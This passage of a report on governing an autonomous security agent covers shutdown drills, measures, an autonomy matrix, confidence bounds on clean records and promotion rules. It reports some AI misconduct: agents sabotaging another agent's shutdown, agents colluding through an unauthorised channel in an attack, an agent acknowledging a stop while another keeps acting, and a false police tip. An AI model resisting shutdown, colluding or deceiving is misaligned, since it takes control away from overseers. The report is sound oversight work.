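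The company then rehearses rollback and escalation. The night analyst reconnects, without the agent's help, a spare laptop that the agent has isolated. The backup administrator re-enables a test account and runs the job that account missed. The company should also send an unannounced approval request at about 02:10, because a daytime drill won't show which approvers silence their phones overnight.

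The last drill before live use checks whether the agent stops. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that agents should get no access to systems until they have passed such a test. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes one for network operators, which the company could adapt:

1. Tell the agent to isolate several spare laptops, including one that is switched off, and to pass a harmless task to the IT support agent.
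2. Withdraw its permission halfway through.
3. Switch on the last laptop and see whether it stays connected. If it doesn't, the request was still waiting in a queue.
4. Try the agent's credential, which should no longer work.
5. Check that the support agent has dropped its task and that the logs record each step.

A message on the agent's own screen isn't enough to show that it has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system that acknowledges a stop order while a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that stopping an agent may require ending its processes, cutting its network access and cutting its link to the computers running the model.

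The company should also test stopping all its agents at once while they are working together. Homeland Security Newswire reports that in the OpenAI test in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports on a controlled experiment with 17 models, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

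The drill should measure how long it takes to stop the agent. When the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review. At the invented company, an hour's delay would let the agent isolate at most five more workstations, because the policy engine enforces that quota even if the agent ignores the order to stop.

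An outside assessor can ask for different evidence at each stage:

| Stage | What the assessor should ask to see |
|---|---|
| Replay | The full list of past incidents, the reason for leaving any out, and thresholds dated before the final scoring |
| Proposal-only trial | Every proposal, and evidence that analysts decided without seeing them |
| Planted cases | The cases the agent failed, who wrote them, and how a do-nothing agent scored |
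| Undo and escalation | Timed records of night drills, including requests that nobody answered |
| Stop drill | Logs from the console and the login server, and a repeat in which the assessor chooses when to stop the agent |
| Live use | The raw counts behind each measure, and a random sample of closed alarms that someone investigated again |

### Measures that check one another

The company should take the counts from the systems the agent acts on, not from the agent's own reports. Each measure can look good for a bad reason, so the company has to read them together.

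| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful containments per 100 actions | Containment actions against harmless targets, divided by all containment actions, times 100 | The agent acts only in the most obvious cases |
| Attacks missed or contained late | Known attacks that nobody contained within a set time, divided by all known attacks | The agent isolates everything, or nobody looks for missed attacks |
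| Time to approval | Median time from request to decision, reported with the share of requests that nobody answered | Approvers agree without reading |
| Refusal rate | Refused requests divided by answered requests | Approvers refuse good requests to seem careful |
| Rollback success | Undo attempts that got the service working within the time limit, divided by all attempts | The company rehearses only easy cases |
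| Rollback duration | Median and longest time from the decision to undo until the service works | The clock stops when the command finishes, before anyone checks the service |

Suppose two agents each handle the same 100 workstation alarms, nine of them real. The first isolates only two machines, both under attack, and misses the other seven attacks, which cost 280,000 on the earlier estimates. The second isolates all 100 machines, and its 91 wrongful containments cost 36,400. The first agent does nearly eight times as much harm, even though it never isolates a machine wrongly.

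In Barnes's results, GPT-5.2, now an old model, made at least one wrongful containment in 33 of its 40 incidents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 18. However, Sonnet contained nothing in 15 incidents, even though all 15 involved an attack. Among the incidents in which each model acted, the rates were 83% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for Sonnet, so most of Sonnet's advantage came from acting less often.

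The overall score ranked the two models in the opposite order, with GPT-5.2 at 3.07 and Sonnet at 2.37, because Barnes capped the penalty for wrongful containments and set no penalty for missed ones. Barnes warns against using that score alone to decide whether to deploy an agent. Counting actions also makes GPT-5.2 look much better than counting incidents does. It averaged about three wrong containment actions for every seven correct ones, but was wrong in 33 of 40 incidents.

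### Recording what the agent may do

The company needs one place to record the agent's authority and what would change it. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which Zeltser summarises for SANS, is a table with a row for each kind of security work in which an agent's mistakes could be costly or hard to reverse. Fuller's matrix lists only actions with standing approval, but Zeltser's also covers work that people still approve or do themselves. It has five levels of autonomy:

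- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the AI recommends and a person acts.
- **Supervised:** the AI acts after a person approves.
- **Conditional:** the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
- **Independent:** the AI acts alone and a person reviews its actions afterwards.

Each kind of action in a row gets its own level. Zeltser's sample row for isolating machines, with invented values, looks roughly like this:

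| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Isolating machines after a detection |
| Autonomy | Independent for reading data, Supervised for isolating machines |
| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation. The incident response lead approves any server, or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk and safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business depends on. Every isolation alerts the lead on call, and the help desk can release a machine in minutes |
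| Re-evaluation and expiry | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent at Supervised or return it there. A quarter of accurate ones is grounds for Conditional, limited to high-confidence detections and five workstations per incident. The row expires on the matrix's default date |

When a row expires, any authority above Supervised drops to Supervised until the accountable person renews it based on the agent's recent record. This keeps forgotten permissions from staying in force, but it also slows containment. For the 02:10 workstation, asking first would have an expected cost of about 810, compared with 364 for isolating it at once. That difference is tolerable for a few nights if somebody answers. The company should still set rows to expire on a weekday morning, when the accountable person is at work.

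The company should count errors it hasn't already accepted, such as isolating a different machine from the one in the evidence or citing a log entry that doesn't exist. It can't copy the trigger of two false isolations because it lets the agent isolate a workstation at a 9% chance of attack, so it expects and accepts that about nine in ten of those isolations will be false.

### What a clean quarter can show

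Suppose the agent isolates 40 workstations in a quarter without any such error. Taneja and Weber use a standard formula to work out what a clean record can rule out:

(1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.05

N is the number of cases the agent handled without error, and ε is the highest error rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence. For 40 cases, ε is 7.2%, because an agent with that error rate would have a one-in-20 chance of handling all 40 without error.

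| Clean cases | Error rate still possible | Time needed at 40 cases a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | Three weeks |
| 40 | 7.2% | Three months |
| 59 | 5% | Four and a half months |
| 149 | 2% | Eleven months |
| 299 | 1% | Almost two years |

A single failure sharply increases the number of test cases needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number from 299 to 473.

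Repeated chances weaken the rule further. An agent with a true error rate of 5% has only a 13% chance of a clean quarter of 40 isolations, but a 42% chance of at least one clean quarter in a year. If the company promotes the agent after its first clean quarter and ignores the other quarters, the company is rewarding luck. The demotion rule is also noisy, since an agent with a 2% error rate would make two or more errors in about one out of every five quarters.

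A quarter with no observed errors is still a reasonable basis for letting the agent isolate workstations. If each error costs 400, an error rate of 7.2% adds only about 29 to the expected cost of an isolation. The policy engine also keeps the agent away from servers, where an error would cost far more. For a more harmful action, the company should decide what error rate it can accept, then work out how many cases it needs.

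Even an agent with a 1% error rate has an 80% chance of making at least one mistake in a year if it isolates 160 workstations. Taneja and Weber also warn about granting many permissions this way. If a company tests 100 permissions separately at 95% confidence, it could wrongly promote about five.

The quarter's results are even weaker evidence about missed attacks. If 9% of the 40 isolations involved real attacks, there were about four, and catching all four is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to 53%.

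### Easy cases and late discoveries

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the agent will face later. If one faulty software update sets off 30 of the 40 alarms, the company has evidence from little more than 11 separate situations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, raises the same concern about trials that share equipment or operators, and notes that such limits don't cover changed conditions.

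People can also make an agent's record look good by giving it easy cases, sometimes without meaning to. If analysts handle the confusing alarms themselves and leave the obvious ones to the agent, its success rate will fall once it gets the confusing ones too. The company should assign alarms at random during the trial or set minimum numbers of difficult ones, such as alarms at night and alarms with planted text.

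Attackers also adapt. If they learn that the agent closes alarms that have a matching change ticket, they can start forging tickets, and last quarter's record contains no forged tickets. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore rules out using expired or contradicted evidence to support a promotion, and suggests stress tests on unfamiliar cases. The company can add new attack methods to its planted cases each quarter.

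Some errors surface only after the quarter has ended. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by Gemini. An employee will usually report a wrongly isolated laptop the same morning, but a missed attacker may stay hidden for months. The company should therefore wait before counting a quarter as free of missed attacks.

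### Why isolations can't earn permission to wipe

Wipes are too rare for the agent to build up a useful record. It would need about 120 cases in a row without a mistake to meet the earlier threshold for wiping immediately. At six wipes a year, that would take 20 years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

Successful isolations don't show that an agent can be trusted to wipe machines, because the two decisions need different evidence. Isolating a workstation is right if it might be under attack, but wiping it is right only if someone has confirmed the infection and checked the copies of its memory and disk. An agent could isolate 300 machines correctly without ever checking whether a disk copy opens. The company could test whether the agent makes these checks by using spare machines with deliberately damaged copies, but the tests would cover only the mistakes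 somebody thought to include.

Taneja and Weber, who build a permission gate for AI agents, don't let agents earn autonomy for the most severe actions. In their system, 13 of 33 kinds of action, including destructive commands, always need a person, because a clean record doesn't make an action easier to undo. Zeltser is less strict. In a sample row on old firewall rules, the agent first disables each rule and keeps a copy, and two clean quarters justify letting it delete rules without approval.

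Zeltser's example is defensible because an engineer can rebuild a firewall rule from the copy, which makes the deletion compensable even though it counts as a delete under Zeltser's own test. That reasoning doesn't extend to the 02:10 wipe, however good the agent's record, because the wipe can wait for a person with little harm.

### Promotion, demotion and a new model

Several published schemes make it harder for an agent to gain autonomy than to lose it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, recommends three to eight work cycles at each level before a promotion, but lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) allows a promotion only if people are correcting the agent's work less often than three review periods earlier and a person authorises the change. The paper acknowledges that corrections may also fall because the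 reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

Quick demotion limits the harm from an agent that has started to fail, but an attacker could exploit it by provoking errors shortly before a real attack. The agent would then have to ask for approval on every workstation when speed mattered most, so the company should put an extra approver on call whenever it demotes the agent. A minimum period before the next promotion would keep chance errors from repeatedly moving the agent between levels.

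Each promotion should change only one limit, so that the company can tell what caused any new errors. The next step might be to let the agent restrict the backup account to the backup server without waiting for a missed deadline. Its record on workstations wouldn't count towards this, so the company would start with proposals again.

The company also has to reconsider the agent's authority when it changes the AI model, because it granted that authority based on the old model's results. *Soei* (2026), a system for coding agents, replays a fixed set of past tasks after changes such as a model upgrade and automatically reduces the agent's autonomy if its results get worse. The company can run both models on the same 200 incidents and look at the incidents where only one model was right. This paired comparison, which *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses for agents that manage networks, needs fewer cases than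 comparing two separate records.

Suppose the old model alone is right in 12 incidents and the new model alone is right in 3. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the company has good reason to keep the new model at Supervised. It should also require its vendor to announce model changes in advance. Otherwise, the agent could respond to a real incident using a model the company has never tested.
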